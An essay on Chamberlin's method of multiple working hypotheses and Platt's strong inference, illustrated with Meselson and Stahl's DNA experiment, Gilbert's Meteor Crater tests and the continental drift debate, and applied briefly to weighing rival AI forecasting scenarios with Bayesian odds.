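# Multiple working hypotheses and strong inference for rival AI scenarios

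## Chamberlin's and Platt's method

Multiple working hypotheses is a method in which an investigator develops every tenable explanation of a phenomenon side by side before favouring any. The American geologist Thomas Chrowder Chamberlin described it in an 1889 lecture, which *Science* published in February 1890. In 1964 John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, added the requirement that each test could rule out at least one of the explanations, and called the result strong inference. Both men wrote mainly about research questions, such as why lakes lie where they do and how cells copy their genes. But the habit they criticised, becoming attached to one explanation and then finding support for it everywhere, is at least as easy to pick up when thinking about the future.

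People who forecast large technological changes often write scenarios, which are dated or ordered accounts of how events could unfold from the present. Good scenarios are full of detail, which makes them easier to believe because each step seems to lead to the next. But detail also makes a scenario less probable, because every added event is one more thing that has to happen. A reader can find no step absurd and come away convinced without asking whether a quite different account would fit the same present-day facts just as well. The author is in a worse position than the reader to ask this, after spending months working on the story.

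National security planners have made this mistake. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a guide that the research institute RAND prepared for the US Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) observed that these planners had typically worked from a single most-likely future, extrapolated from current trends. Dewar and colleagues thought this was reasonable during the Cold War. After the Soviet empire collapsed, no single future was very likely, and a plan that assumed one could be seriously wrong.

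### Three ways of holding an explanation

Chamberlin's *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* distinguishes three ways people explain nature. In the oldest, the method of the ruling theory, someone hastily explains a new phenomenon, then gives the same explanation for similar cases to be consistent. The explanation soon becomes a general theory, though its only support is that first quick look. Its originator holds it tentatively, or believes he does, but Chamberlin argues that people feel about their own seemingly successful explanations as parents feel about a child, so he becomes only "lovingly tentative" about it.

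Once a researcher becomes attached to a theory, he unintentionally notices and magnifies the facts that fit it and looks for more of them. He is indifferent to facts that don't fit, and when he can't ignore them, he bends the theory to suit the facts and the facts to suit the theory. Chamberlin described four stages in which a premature explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted theory, and finally a ruling theory. At the last stage, the theory determines which facts the researcher looks for and how he interprets them, and there is little hope for his work unless the theory happens to be true. Even a researcher who holds a theory provisionally for years can end up having looked at only one side of the question.

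Chamberlin rewrote the lecture for geologists in 1897, and the *Journal of Geology* later reprinted that version as Raup and Chamberlin (1995), *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, with an introduction by the palaeontologist David Raup. The 1897 version adds an example. Ancient philosophers explained rising bodies by a principle of "levity". Each rising body they explained this way felt like fresh confirmation, but even a thousand such explanations added no evidence, because nobody had asked what else could make a body rise. Similarly, when someone reads each week's news through one scenario, every event seems to confirm it.

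A sound observation can mislead in this way. Railsback (2004), in *T. C. Chamberlin's "Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses"*, a short version of the argument for students, imagined a geologist who finds a breccia, a rock made of broken fragments. Movement along a fault can produce one, but so can a rockfall, the collapse of ground over dissolved salt, or a meteorite impact. The geologist favours faulting, looks for a fault, finds one and goes home satisfied, although the fault is there only by coincidence. If he had kept the other possibilities in view, he might also have noticed that the breccia lay in a circle along just one part of the fault and contained shatter cones, which are marks of an impact.

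Chamberlin rejected one cure for these problems, which was to forbid theorising and only collect facts. Reformers had tried this within living memory, but he thought that facts without meaning kill interest in the work and that wanting to know causes is noble. He preferred the working hypothesis, the second of his three methods, which many of his contemporaries took to be the scientific method itself. A researcher using this method treats the hypothesis as a guide to where to look for facts, and cares more about what he finds than about the hypothesis. Chamberlin thought this a great improvement but not a stable one, because people grow attached to a hypothesis as readily as to a theory, and a single working hypothesis very easily becomes a ruling theory.

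In the third method, the investigator tries to think of every rational explanation of a phenomenon and to develop each tenable one, including those he must adopt from other people. Chamberlin compared him to the parent of a family, who divides his affection among his hypotheses and knows that some will fail early. The method relies on a fact about feelings, that divided affection is weaker, rather than on a rule of logic, which may be why the advice has always struck some scientists as naive. In his introduction, Raup reported two standing complaints: that nobody could be so impartial, and that the method would not work if they could. The Princeton petrologist A. F. Buddington put the second as "No progress without prejudice!"

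Chamberlin partly answered the first complaint in his 1897 text. He conceded that an investigator cannot always treat hypotheses equally. A season's fieldwork may have to follow the lines that one hypothesis suggests, and the extra attention may strengthen or refute it. He called this a matter of executive detail. He also argued that work on one hypothesis serves the others. For example, the zoologist Louis Agassiz, who rejected evolution, wrote about "prophetic" characters in animals, and evolutionists then found his material helpful for their own account of undifferentiated types. Holding rival explanations also sharpens each of them, because the investigator has to work out where they differ.

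### The Great Lakes

Chamberlin's main illustration was a debate among geologists about how the Great Lakes basins formed. One group held that they were old river valleys whose outlets had been blocked by glacial debris. Another held that the ice had dug them, because lobes of ice had filled the basins and the glacial debris on the far side contained much material from the basin floors. A third attributed the basins to the crust sagging under the weight of the ice and contracting in its cold.

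Each party had good evidence, and Chamberlin thought each was right up to a point. The valleys did exist before the ice came, the ice did scrape them, and the sagging accounted for features that the other two causes could not easily explain. He doubted whether even the three together were enough. The remaining question was how much each agency contributed, and in what way. A geologist whose working hypothesis is glacial erosion is unlikely to ask that question, because he has found a real cause and the search feels finished. Chamberlin thought people were very prone to mistake one cause for the whole explanation.

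Chamberlin drew a stronger conclusion than the lake basin example supports. He wrote that the true explanation is "necessarily complex". That seems right for lake basins, but as a general rule it assumes part of the answer before the investigation starts. Some phenomena have one main cause. Raup wondered how Chamberlin would have taken the modern view that one asteroid triggered the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. An investigator who assumes in advance that there must be several causes also has a ruling theory, though a more modest one than most.

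### Forecasts, helms and scales

The 1890 lecture also discusses using the method in practical affairs, a subject Chamberlin cut from the version for geologists. He was thinking more of the inquiries that come before an enterprise than of running it. Nobody begins an enterprise knowing all the factors that will affect it. Chamberlin wrote that a person with one preconceived theory of what will happen is almost certain to misread events when they come. He recommended having "hypothetical forecasts of the various contingencies that may arise" instead.

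Chamberlin claimed that someone who has imagined several courses of events will recognise more quickly which one is under way and will be prepared to act in any of them. He did not argue that a person with five forecasts assigns truer probabilities than a person with one, only that they are less likely to misinterpret what they see. His only support for these claims was an appeal to his readers' own experience. Platt quoted the 1897 text and made it famous again, but that version lacks the passage that bears most directly on forecasting.

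Chamberlin acknowledged that the method has drawbacks. It is hard to put into words, because he believed a mind can hold several lines of thought at once but a sentence can express only one, and people who think this way tend to fall silent. Students also dislike it, since they would rather hear that glaciers carved the Great Lakes than estimate how much each of three agents contributed. Scenario writers face the same difficulty with their readers, because a narrative follows a single line of events and four weighted narratives are duller to read than one. Railsback's simple remedy, which is probably right, is to keep the list of hypotheses on paper, because one of them will come to dominate if they are kept only in the head.

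The second drawback is vacillation. Someone who follows the balance of evidence may change course at every difficulty, and Chamberlin admitted that holding steadily to a poorer policy can beat wavering between better ones. The third is delay. Weighing every small piece of evidence takes time, and in what he called the gross affairs of life, a quick decision with some error is often worth more than an exact one that comes late. He gave no rule for when to stop weighing and act, and it is not obvious that one exists.

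### Platt's steps and Bacon's fingerposts

Platt (1964) began *Strong Inference* by observing that some sciences were moving much faster than others, perhaps ten times faster, though his colleagues were too polite to say so. He attributed the difference more to a way of working than to the subject matter, the money or the people. Molecular biologists and high-energy physicists used this method, a repeated cycle of three steps, every day and taught it to their students.

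1. Think of alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise a crucial experiment, one whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them, as nearly as possible.
3. Carry it out so that the result is clean.

The experimenter then repeats the procedure with finer hypotheses about whatever is left. Platt compared this to climbing a tree, where the result of an experiment decides which branch to take at each fork. He reported that the blackboards of Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge had such trees on them on any given morning. The newest result was at the top. Below it were two or three explanations, or a list of what the experimenter might have done wrong, and below those were experiments that could rule some of them out.

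Platt condensed the method for everyday use into what he called The Question. A scientist who hears a theory asks what experiment could disprove it, and one who hears about an experiment asks what hypothesis it disproves. The first half of The Question helps identify theories that can explain any result. Platt told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a chemistry professor who was explaining why a certain bond is longer in one compound than in another. When a student objected that the table showed it was shorter, the professor replied that this was still easy to understand, and explained that too. Biologists know the same fault in adaptive stories, which explain a trait by some advantage it is supposed to give. The second half helps identify careful measurements that would not have changed anyone's opinion, whatever the result.

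Platt drew on Chamberlin's multiple hypotheses to make disproof easier for scientists to accept. A scientist with only one hypothesis is personally defeated when it is refuted, but if everyone holds several, the hypotheses can be tested against each other without anyone losing. Platt's evidence that the method caused rapid progress was a set of successes he had selected, with no comparison group, and later critics have challenged it. The logic of the method's steps does not depend on that causal claim.

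Platt traced the logic to Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman whose book on scientific method, *The New Organon*, appeared in 1620. Bacon gave the name "Instances of the Fingerpost" to observations that settle a choice between causes, after the signposts that stand where roads part. His Latin phrase was *instantiae crucis*, instances of the cross, which is the source of the word "crucial" in "crucial experiment". In one example, he considered whether heavy bodies tend downwards by their own nature or are attracted by the Earth, in which case the attraction should weaken with distance. He proposed taking two clocks that keep the same time, one driven by lead weights and the other by a spring, and carrying the first to the top of a high steeple. If it slowed down there, the Earth's attraction would be the cause of weight.

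Bacon's treatment of the tides is longer and more instructive. If the sea sloshes like water in a basin, a flood on one shore requires an ebb on the other. Observers had reported that Florida and Spain flood at the same hour, but Bacon saw that the sloshing theory could still be true if water was pouring into the Atlantic from another ocean and flooding both shores together. The test was therefore whether the Pacific coasts were also in flood at that hour, which would leave no place for the ebb. He suggested asking the people of Panama and Lima. He also noted that his conclusion assumed the Earth stands still, and considered what would change if it turned. Later writers call such a belief an auxiliary assumption, meaning something further that one must accept to get a prediction out of a hypothesis. When the prediction fails, the auxiliary assumption may be what is false, rather than the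 hypothesis.

Bacon drew one of his forks well but derived the wrong prediction for one of its branches. He considered whether a force from above might draw the sea up, and reasoned that it would act most strongly on the middle of the sea, so that at ebb the surface should stand higher in mid-channel than at the shores. If soundings in a strait showed otherwise, the idea "must be utterly rejected". The pull of the Moon and the Sun does raise the tides, but straits do not bulge in the middle at every ebb. Accurate soundings would therefore have led Bacon to discard the explanation nearest to the truth.

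### Three models of DNA replication

A successful test of three rival models of how DNA is copied shows how much care such tests require. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA, the molecule that carries heredity, consists of two strands wound round each other, and that a cell copies it by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. On this semiconservative model, every daughter molecule has one old strand and one new one. Many scientists doubted that such long strands could unwind without tangling. On the conservative model, the old double helix stays whole and somehow serves as a pattern for an entirely new one. The physicist Max Delbrück suggested a third scheme, now known as the dispersive model, in which the strands break at short intervals and rejoin, so that every strand in the daughter molecules contains both old and new pieces.

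Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl, both 24 when they met in 1954, found a way to tell old DNA from new. *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli* (Meselson and Stahl, 1958) describes how they grew bacteria for 14 generations on a heavy form of nitrogen, until all the DNA was heavy, and then abruptly switched them to ordinary, lighter nitrogen. They took samples as the population doubled and spun the DNA in a solution of caesium chloride. The solution becomes denser towards the bottom of the tube, and DNA collects in a band at the level that matches its own density. Heavy and light DNA differed in density by only 0.014 grams per cubic centimetre, but the bands were sharp enough to distinguish them.

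| Model | After one generation | After two generations | First-generation DNA, heated to separate the strands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Two bands, heavy and light | A quarter heavy, three quarters light | Heavy strands and light strands |
| Semiconservative | One band, halfway | Half halfway, half light | Heavy strands and light strands |
| Dispersive | One band, halfway | One band, closer to light | Strands of mixed density only |
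| Result | One band, halfway | Halfway and light, in equal amounts | Heavy and light strands, in equal amounts |

After one generation, every molecule lay in a single band, at 50 ± 2 per cent of the distance between heavy and light. This ruled out the conservative model, which predicts separate heavy and light bands. It did not rule out the dispersive model, which predicts the same single band as Watson and Crick's. The second generation distinguished between those two. Under the dispersive model, each molecule is a patchwork of old and new DNA and so are its copies, so all the DNA should have moved together towards the light end. Instead, half of it stayed in the intermediate band and half was wholly light.

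Meselson and Stahl also heated first-generation DNA at 100 degrees for half an hour. It separated into heavy and light pieces, each with about half the original molecular weight. Patchwork strands could not have separated this way, and they ruled out Delbrück's scheme at this point in their 1958 paper. The heat test alone could not have ruled out the conservative model, which also predicts heavy strands and light strands, as the table shows.

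Platt described the experiment as a choice between two possibilities, that the strands stay together or that they separate. With only those two, the first generation seems to settle the question. Once the third model is on the list, the first generation gives only part of the answer, and the investigator knows that he has to wait for another round of growth. Adding an alternative changed which observation would be decisive, and much of the practical value of Chamberlin's list comes from this effect.

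The clean result also took two years to reach, although the final experiment took two days, as Meselson and Stahl (2019) recalled in *How DNA Replicates*. They began with a virus that infects bacteria and whose DNA molecules exchange pieces as it multiplies. They did not realize that over several generations these exchanges would mix old and new DNA, whatever the copying mechanism. When Meselson first ran the experiment with bacteria, he saw the three bands he had hoped for, old, hybrid and new, but only because he had combined two samples taken at different times. In a correct run the three never occur together. Stahl had warned him that he might mix up the tubes.

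In their 1958 paper, Meselson and Stahl emphasised that they had not shown the two subunits to be single strands of the kind Watson and Crick described. Salmon DNA had not split in half when heated in a similar way, and on one interpretation that difference was evidence against the Watson-Crick structure being enough to explain their results. Delbrück, whose own model the result had just contradicted, called it "world shaking" and shut the two of them in a tower room at a marine station until they had drafted the paper.

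### Survivors or exclusions

Chamberlin's and Platt's methods are easy to confuse, partly because Platt presented Chamberlin's as the missing part of his own. Chamberlin hoped that several of his hypotheses would survive the research, because several causes had usually been at work. "Honors must often be divided between hypotheses", he wrote in the text that Platt used. Platt, by contrast, considered a conclusion insecure, and in need of rechecking, unless it ruled something out. Elliott and Brook (2007), in *Revisiting Chamberlin*, complained that later scientists had often forgotten or misrepresented the core of Chamberlin's message, and they stressed his attention to complexity as well as to causes.

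Whether Chamberlin or Platt is right depends on the hypotheses. The three models that Meselson and Stahl tested in bacteria were true rivals, because a DNA molecule could not both keep its two old strands together and separate them. Rivers, ice and a sagging crust can all have helped form the same lake basin. A geologist can prove that ice scraped the basin of Lake Superior without disproving that a river valley was there before. To use Platt's steps, he must first restate the hypotheses so that they conflict, for instance by claiming either that ice removed more than half of the missing rock or that it removed less. These claims are harder to test, but a result could count against one of them.

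Disputes about AI involve both rival and compatible hypotheses. "AI systems will take over most AI research by a given year" and "they will not" are rivals. People often argue as if "AI will advance quickly" and "businesses will adopt it slowly" were rivals too, but both can be true, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

Both men also relied on the list of hypotheses containing the true one. At a conference in 1958, the physicist Leo Szilard told biologists that if they stopped to think about how proteins could possibly be made, they would find about five ways, not fifty, and that a few experiments would distinguish them. For problems where nobody can list the possibilities so confidently, Railsback's version of the method usefully adds an explicit entry for "none of the above". Railsback also allowed for a hypothesis that is too expensive to test, such as one that needs a deep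 borehole. It should not stop work on the others, but it is a reminder that they may all be false. When "none of the above" is given a probability, it becomes a remainder hypothesis, and in forecasting that probability can be large.

### Odds instead of verdicts

Few observations about human affairs exclude anything outright. A scenario's author can nearly always say that the event was merely unlucky, or late. Chamberlin's own image of the scales suggests a way to handle this, since a grain on one side tips the balance a little without emptying the other pan. Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that governs how evidence should change belief, does the same with numbers. Its handiest form compares two hypotheses, A and B, in the light of an observation E:

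**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

or, written out,

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)].

The prior odds are how much more probable A seemed than B before the observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. An event that A makes very likely is no evidence for A if B makes it just as likely, which is why the thousand applications of levity did not support the theory.

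Suppose a forecaster gives a fast scenario a probability of 25 per cent and a slow one 75 per cent, so the odds are 1 to 3. Some event that might happen next year has a 60 per cent chance if the fast scenario is right and a 20 per cent chance if the slow one is. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, and the odds become even. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, and the odds become 1 to 6, which puts the fast scenario at about 14 per cent. Either result changes the probabilities without ruling out either scenario.

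Platt's exclusion is the extreme case, in which one hypothesis gives the observation a probability of zero. Meselson and Stahl came close to that with the conservative model. Their first-generation result did not distinguish the semiconservative model from the dispersive one, because both predicted it equally well, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. In real experiments the probability also stays above zero, because tubes get mixed up. If a band that one hypothesis forbids would appear by accident one time in fifty, seeing it once multiplies the odds in favor of a rival that predicts it by about fifty, rather than by infinity.

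The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to get right. The forecaster has to write down both probabilities before the event, because afterwards an author attached to a scenario will conclude that it made the event likely all along, as the chemistry professor did with his bond. The forecaster can multiply ratios from successive observations only if each ratio accounts for what the earlier observations already revealed. Three news reports of one laboratory result, for example, should not be counted as three pieces of evidence. Turning the odds back into percentages, as in the example, also assumes that either A or B is true. If the list includes a remainder hypothesis, the forecaster has to estimate how probable the event would be if neither scenario were right, which is hard because nobody has described what would happen in that case.

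### Terms for the AI disputes

A signpost, for rival scenarios, is an observable event or measurement that should come before the final outcome and to which the scenarios give different probabilities. It is usually weaker evidence than Bacon's fingerpost, since it shifts the odds but seldom rules a scenario out. Dewar and colleagues used the word for an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable, and they warned planners to choose signposts that are unambiguous and not staged to mislead them. One common candidate is an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers with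 little or no human help, and the scenario *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up sharply around the time that it arrives. Definitions of strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, forecasters who disagree about almost everything after the next few years, defines it as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do at least as well, and faster and cheaper.

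## Meteor Crater and continental drift: two wrong verdicts in geology

Six years after Chamberlin's lecture, Grove Karl Gilbert told the scientific societies of Washington how he had used the same method to investigate the origin of Meteor Crater in Arizona. Gilbert was chief geologist of the US Geological Survey and one of the most admired scientists in the country. He credited Chamberlin, listed rival explanations, and devised crucial tests to decide between the best two. The tests gave clear results, but he reached the wrong conclusion.

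### Gilbert's two tests

Meteor Crater, called Coon Butte in the 1890s, is a bowl about three quarters of a mile across in a flat limestone plain. Its floor lies 400 feet below the plain, and its rim of upturned and broken rock stands 150 to 200 feet above the plain. Gilbert's *The Origin of Hypotheses, Illustrated by the Discussion of a Topographic Problem* (1896) lists three things that needed explaining: a crater with no volcanic rock in it, lumps of metallic iron on the ground nearby, and the presence of both in one place.

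Shepherds who found the iron in 1886 supposed that a single explosion had thrown out the rock and the iron together. The mineralogist A. E. Foote ruled this out in 1891 by identifying the iron as meteoritic. Gilbert heard Foote's talk and suggested that a much larger member of the same meteor shower had made the crater. He sent a colleague, Willard Johnson, to examine the site. Johnson first thought that molten rock had pushed the strata up into a dome, but dropped the idea when he found no igneous rock. He then proposed that volcanic heat had turned underground water to steam, which burst out, and that the iron had fallen there by chance.

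Gilbert went to Arizona expecting to confirm an impact. A steam explosion could explain the hole, but only an impact explained why meteoritic iron lay all around it. He estimated that the odds against the crater and the iron being in the same place by chance were at least 800 to 1. He added, correctly, that this did not make an impact 800 times as probable as steam, though it was a fair reason to lean towards an impact until there was more direct evidence.

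He couldn't afford to dig or drill for the meteorite, so he looked for two indirect signs of it.

| Test | If a buried iron meteorite made the crater | If steam made the crater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic survey | Compass readings shift near the crater | Readings are the same everywhere | No shift larger than the errors of measurement |
| Volume of rim against hollow | The rim is larger, because the meteorite fills part of the hole | The two are equal | 82 million cubic yards each |

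Marcus Baker, an expert magnetic observer, took readings along two lines that crossed the crater at right angles, one extending three and a half miles out onto the plain. Later tests of the instruments beside iron cannon of known weight at the Washington Navy Yard showed how much iron he could have missed. A ball of iron 1,500 feet across would have had to lie at least 50 miles down to go undetected, and a ball 500 feet across at least 10 miles.

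For the second test, Gilbert mapped the crater at ten-foot contour intervals and reconstructed the original plain. He calculated that the rock in the rim would exactly fill the hole. Experiments with clay balls fired at a clay target had led him to expect a meteorite about 1,500 feet across, with a volume of 60 million cubic yards. He thought a body half as wide was possible but not probable.

Both results counted against an impact, so Gilbert turned to steam, the only surviving theory, and checked it too. A rough calculation suggested that steam could supply enough energy. Steam had blown a much larger hole in the Japanese mountain Bandai in 1888, and the nearest volcanic crater to Coon Butte was only ten miles away. Lonar Lake in India was also a close match, and the geologist William Blanford had said that only a volcanic explosion could have made it. Geologists now think that a meteorite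 made Lonar as well, so one of Gilbert's best confirmations was another impact crater mistaken for a volcanic one.

### The meteorite's size and survival

Daniel Barringer, a Philadelphia mining engineer, heard about the crater in 1902 and secured the mining rights before seeing it. He and his partner Benjamin Tilghman soon found evidence that steam could not easily explain. The Barringer Crater Company's *Unique History and Fascinating Science* lists their main points, including millions of tons of finely powdered silica, rock layers on the rim in reverse order, and iron mixed in with the ejected rock. If the iron had fallen at another time, it should have formed a separate layer. In 1908 the geologist George Merrill added that the beds under the crater were undisturbed, so the force could not have come from below.

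Merrill also suggested that much of the meteorite had evaporated, as Masaitis recounts in *The Meteor Crater, Arizona*. Barringer would not accept this. Like Gilbert, he believed that an impact must have left a huge mass of iron under the crater floor. Gilbert had ruled out an impact because the iron was missing, but Barringer was sure of the impact and spent the rest of his life drilling for the iron. In 1929 the astronomer F. R. Moulton calculated that the meteorite had weighed less than 500,000 tons, against Barringer's estimate of ten million, and that most of it had vaporized. By then Barringer and his backers had spent more than $600,000, according to *Mineral discovery ends Meteor Crater debate* (Rosen, 2015). Barringer died of a heart attack a week after Moulton's final report arrived.

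Many geologists did not accept that an impact had made the crater until 1960, when Edward Chao, Eugene Shoemaker and Beth Madsen reported finding coesite in its sandstone. Coesite has the same chemical composition as quartz but forms at much higher pressure, which steam cannot produce. The chemist Loring Coes had first made it in a laboratory in 1953. Shoemaker also compared the crater with those left by shallow nuclear tests in Nevada and found the same reversed layers around them. That comparison alone pointed only to a violent shock near the surface, but the coesite ruled out steam as the cause.

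The Barringer Crater Company, which owns the site, estimates that the meteorite weighed 300,000 tons and was travelling at 12 kilometres per second. A ball of iron that heavy would be roughly 140 feet across, less than a tenth of the width Gilbert thought likely, with a volume of about 50,000 cubic yards. Even if it had survived whole, Gilbert's volume test could not have worked, because the iron would have displaced less than a tenth of one per cent of the 82 million cubic yards he was measuring, too little for any survey of the time to detect.

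The magnetic test was better because, judging by the Navy Yard figures, an intact iron ball of that size would probably have affected the instruments from a mile or more away. It failed because most of the iron had melted and sprayed across the landscape. Both tests therefore relied on the auxiliary assumption that a large body had survived the collision, though the volume test depended mainly on the body's size and the magnetic test on its survival.

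Gilbert's error about size came from his experiments with clay balls. A clay ball makes a hole by pushing material aside, so it has to be fairly big compared with the hole. A meteorite arriving at 12 kilometres per second creates a shock wave, here with the energy of about 2.5 million tons of TNT, and can open a crater nearly thirty times its width. Gilbert had carefully tested his assumption that his instruments were sensitive enough, but he could not reproduce an impact at that speed.

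Gilbert knew his conclusion was open to doubt. Edwin Howell, who had handled much of the iron, suggested that the lumps had been embedded in a larger mass of stone or iron sulphide, which would hardly affect a compass. Howell also pointed out that the impact might have compressed the rock underneath, making the comparison of volumes unreliable. Neither suggestion was correct, but both rightly questioned the assumptions behind Gilbert's tests. Gilbert published them in the same lecture and said they reopened a question he had thought settled. His colleagues at the Survey were less careful and defended the steam explanation for decades, partly out of respect for him and partly because Barringer kept insulting them.

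### Duhem's objection

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had published the core of a general argument about such cases in 1894. A scientist never tests a hypothesis alone, but always together with its auxiliary assumptions. For the magnetic survey, the reasoning has this form:

If a meteorite made the crater, and it was large, was made of iron, and survived in one piece, the compass readings will shift.

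The readings do not shift.

Therefore at least one of the four statements is false.

The investigator cannot tell from logic alone which statement is wrong. Gilbert rejected the first, Howell questioned the third, and Merrill and Moulton later showed that the fourth was wrong. Later philosophers broadened the argument into what is called the Duhem–Quine thesis. Ariew argues in *Duhem thesis* that this differs from Duhem's own version, on which Duhem put many limits. The limited version is enough to cast doubt on Gilbert's rejection of the first statement.

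Duhem's second objection was that disproving one of two hypotheses in physics doesn't establish the other, because a physicist can never be sure that nobody will think of a third. In mathematics it can, because the two possibilities may cover every case. Gilbert's list of hypotheses was incomplete in this way, because he had not considered a small, fast meteorite that was destroyed as it made the crater. Warren Upham had come closest to this idea by combining the two main theories, proposing that a meteorite had set off a volcanic explosion that was ready to happen. Gilbert rightly objected that Upham's proposal needed a coincidence of time as well as place. The crater was in fact formed by both a collision and an explosion, but no volcano was involved.

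Bayes' rule shows how much the unexamined assumption mattered. Iron around the crater was nearly certain if a meteorite had made it and, on Gilbert's estimate, had at most about one chance in 800 if steam had, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 800 in favour of an impact. If he had started with odds of 10 to 1 against an impact, since nobody had yet identified an impact crater on Earth, the iron would have moved them to 80 to 1 in favour. Both test results were almost certain if steam had made the crater. If Gilbert had allowed even one chance in ten that an impact would leave no large body behind, those results would have lowered the odds only to about 8 to 1 in favour of an impact.

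The starting odds here are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. To overturn the evidence of the iron, Gilbert had to be almost certain that the meteorite would still be there. The second test also added little to the first, because the impact hypothesis would fail both if the meteorite no longer existed, so he effectively counted one piece of evidence twice. Even someone as fair-minded as Gilbert can wrongly exclude a hypothesis he has listed. It would have been safer to mark the impact as less likely and keep it on the list.

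### Platt's critics

Platt told scientists to look for experiments that exclude hypotheses, so Duhem's argument applies to him. O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, included it among eight objections. Three others are historical: Platt never showed that the fast-moving sciences used his method more than the slow ones, closer study of his own examples does not support him, and scientists have made important advances in other ways. The other four are that nobody can list every possible hypothesis, that Platt assumed there is one scientific method, that he was vague about how to carry out his steps, and that he neglected the background knowledge that goes into framing a problem. Someone who asks what causes depression, for example, may need years of research to find a better question before any list of rival answers is worth testing.

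They took another example from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, according to *Philosophy of science*, a set of online reading notes. People once argued that the Earth could not be moving because a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. The observation was correct, but the argument wrongly assumed that a falling stone does not share the Earth's motion, and people needed a new theory of motion to see the mistake.

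E. M. Hafner and S. Presswood had already challenged Platt in a 1965 *Science* paper, *Strong Inference and Weak Interactions*. High-energy physics was one of Platt's two model fields, and Hafner and Presswood looked at its research on the weak force, which is responsible for some kinds of radioactive decay. They argued that scientific work seldom follows such a tidy scheme. Research on the weak force also includes a case that contrasts with Gilbert's. In 1958 Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann published a theory of the weak force that several experiments contradicted. They correctly suggested that the experiments were wrong, whereas someone strictly following Platt's steps would have dropped the theory.

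*Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?* (McDonald, 1992) went further and denied that strong inference has any advantage over testing one hypothesis at a time. It described an experiment in which people who ran strong tests were much less likely to find the truth than people who ran simple tests of a false hypothesis. This is only one experiment, so it is weak evidence about how whole sciences progress.

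The usual reply is that Platt was describing a working ideal rather than a logic of proof. R. H. Davis argued in 2006 that both critics and admirers had taken the article far too seriously, since it was "an inspirational tract". Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing theories of consciousness*, accept Duhem's point but still recommend strong inference as one important tool among others. They applied it to two theories of how people perceive complex scenes. The result favoured one theory, and they then listed the assumptions that could have misled them, much as Gilbert did with Howell's objections.

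This reply seems right, but accepting it means conceding a lot. The historical objections undercut Platt's claim that his method makes a science move faster, and Duhem's argument means that "exclude" must nearly always be read as "make less likely". Neither is a reason to go back to a single hypothesis, because that needs auxiliary assumptions too, and an investigator without a rival in mind has less reason to examine them.

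The biologist Douglas Fudge, who gives Platt's article to every new member of his laboratory, has students ask before running a test whether the hypothesis could still be true if its prediction turned out false. If it could, the prediction is weak and probably not worth testing. This check would have helped Gilbert in Arizona. The impact hypothesis could easily be true even if his volume test failed, since the meteorite only had to be smaller than he supposed.

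### Wegener and the American geologists

Gilbert considered the correct explanation and tested it, but many American geologists did not think continental drift deserved to be considered or tested. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. This would explain why distant coasts share fossils and why rocks record climates that do not fit their present latitudes. Geologists debated drift widely in the 1920s, and Americans were especially hostile. Drift is now part of plate tectonics, the central theory of the earth sciences.

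The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, attributes some of this hostility to American geologists' commitment to the method of multiple working hypotheses, which they regarded as the right way to do science and associated with democracy. They thought a good scientist weighed the alternatives, stayed close to the observations and made modest claims. Wegener seemed to have started with a grand theory, a "ruling theory" in Chamberlin's terms, and then looked for support. Chamberlin's son Rollin, also a geologist, wrote a paper of objections for the American Association of Petroleum Geologists' 1926 symposium on drift.

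Oreskes gives two further reasons. One concerns isostasy, the principle that mountains stand high because they float on denser material below. John Pratt held that they float because their rock is lighter, and George Airy that they float because the crust beneath them is thicker. American surveyors had used Pratt's version to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States with great precision, and came to treat that success as proof of his version over Airy's. Drifting continents would squeeze and thicken the crust, which did not fit Pratt's version, so the surveyors rejected drift. The other reason was the geologists' rule of interpreting the past by the present. If continents had moved, fossils of tropical animals would no longer be a safe guide to where the tropics had been.

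Textbooks usually give a simpler explanation, that nobody could say what force would move a continent. Oreskes calls this false. Several scientists proposed causes, and the best came from the British geologist Arthur Holmes, who argued that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the Earth's mantle that carry the continents along. Geologists read Holmes widely and many thought he had found the answer, but American opposition did not weaken. This is good evidence that the lack of a mechanism was not the only reason for the opposition. It may still have mattered, because Holmes could not show that the currents existed, and a sceptic could reasonably have waited for more evidence.

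Neither explanation fits the pattern of support well. In Germany, according to the physicist James Trefil, geologists who worked on rocks generally opposed Wegener, while theoretical geophysicists supported him. If the lack of a force to move continents had been the main difficulty, the geophysicists should have been harder to persuade. American ideals of method can hardly explain the German geologists' opposition either. The historian Henry Frankel proposes that geologists judged drift by the rocks they knew. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* reports that a larger share of geologists accepted drift in Europe's colonies and former colonies than in Europe, which fits Frankel's explanation better than the other two. One of drift's strongest defenders, Alexander du Toit, was South African.

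These explanations are compatible, so evidence for one does not count much against the others. American geologists were attached to both Chamberlin's method and Pratt's isostasy, so comparing countries cannot separate the effects of the two. The critics' own words cannot settle the question either, because people who dislike a conclusion for other reasons often complain about the method. The evidence supports the modest claim that the ideal of multiple hypotheses helped Americans dismiss Wegener and gave them a respectable way to do so.

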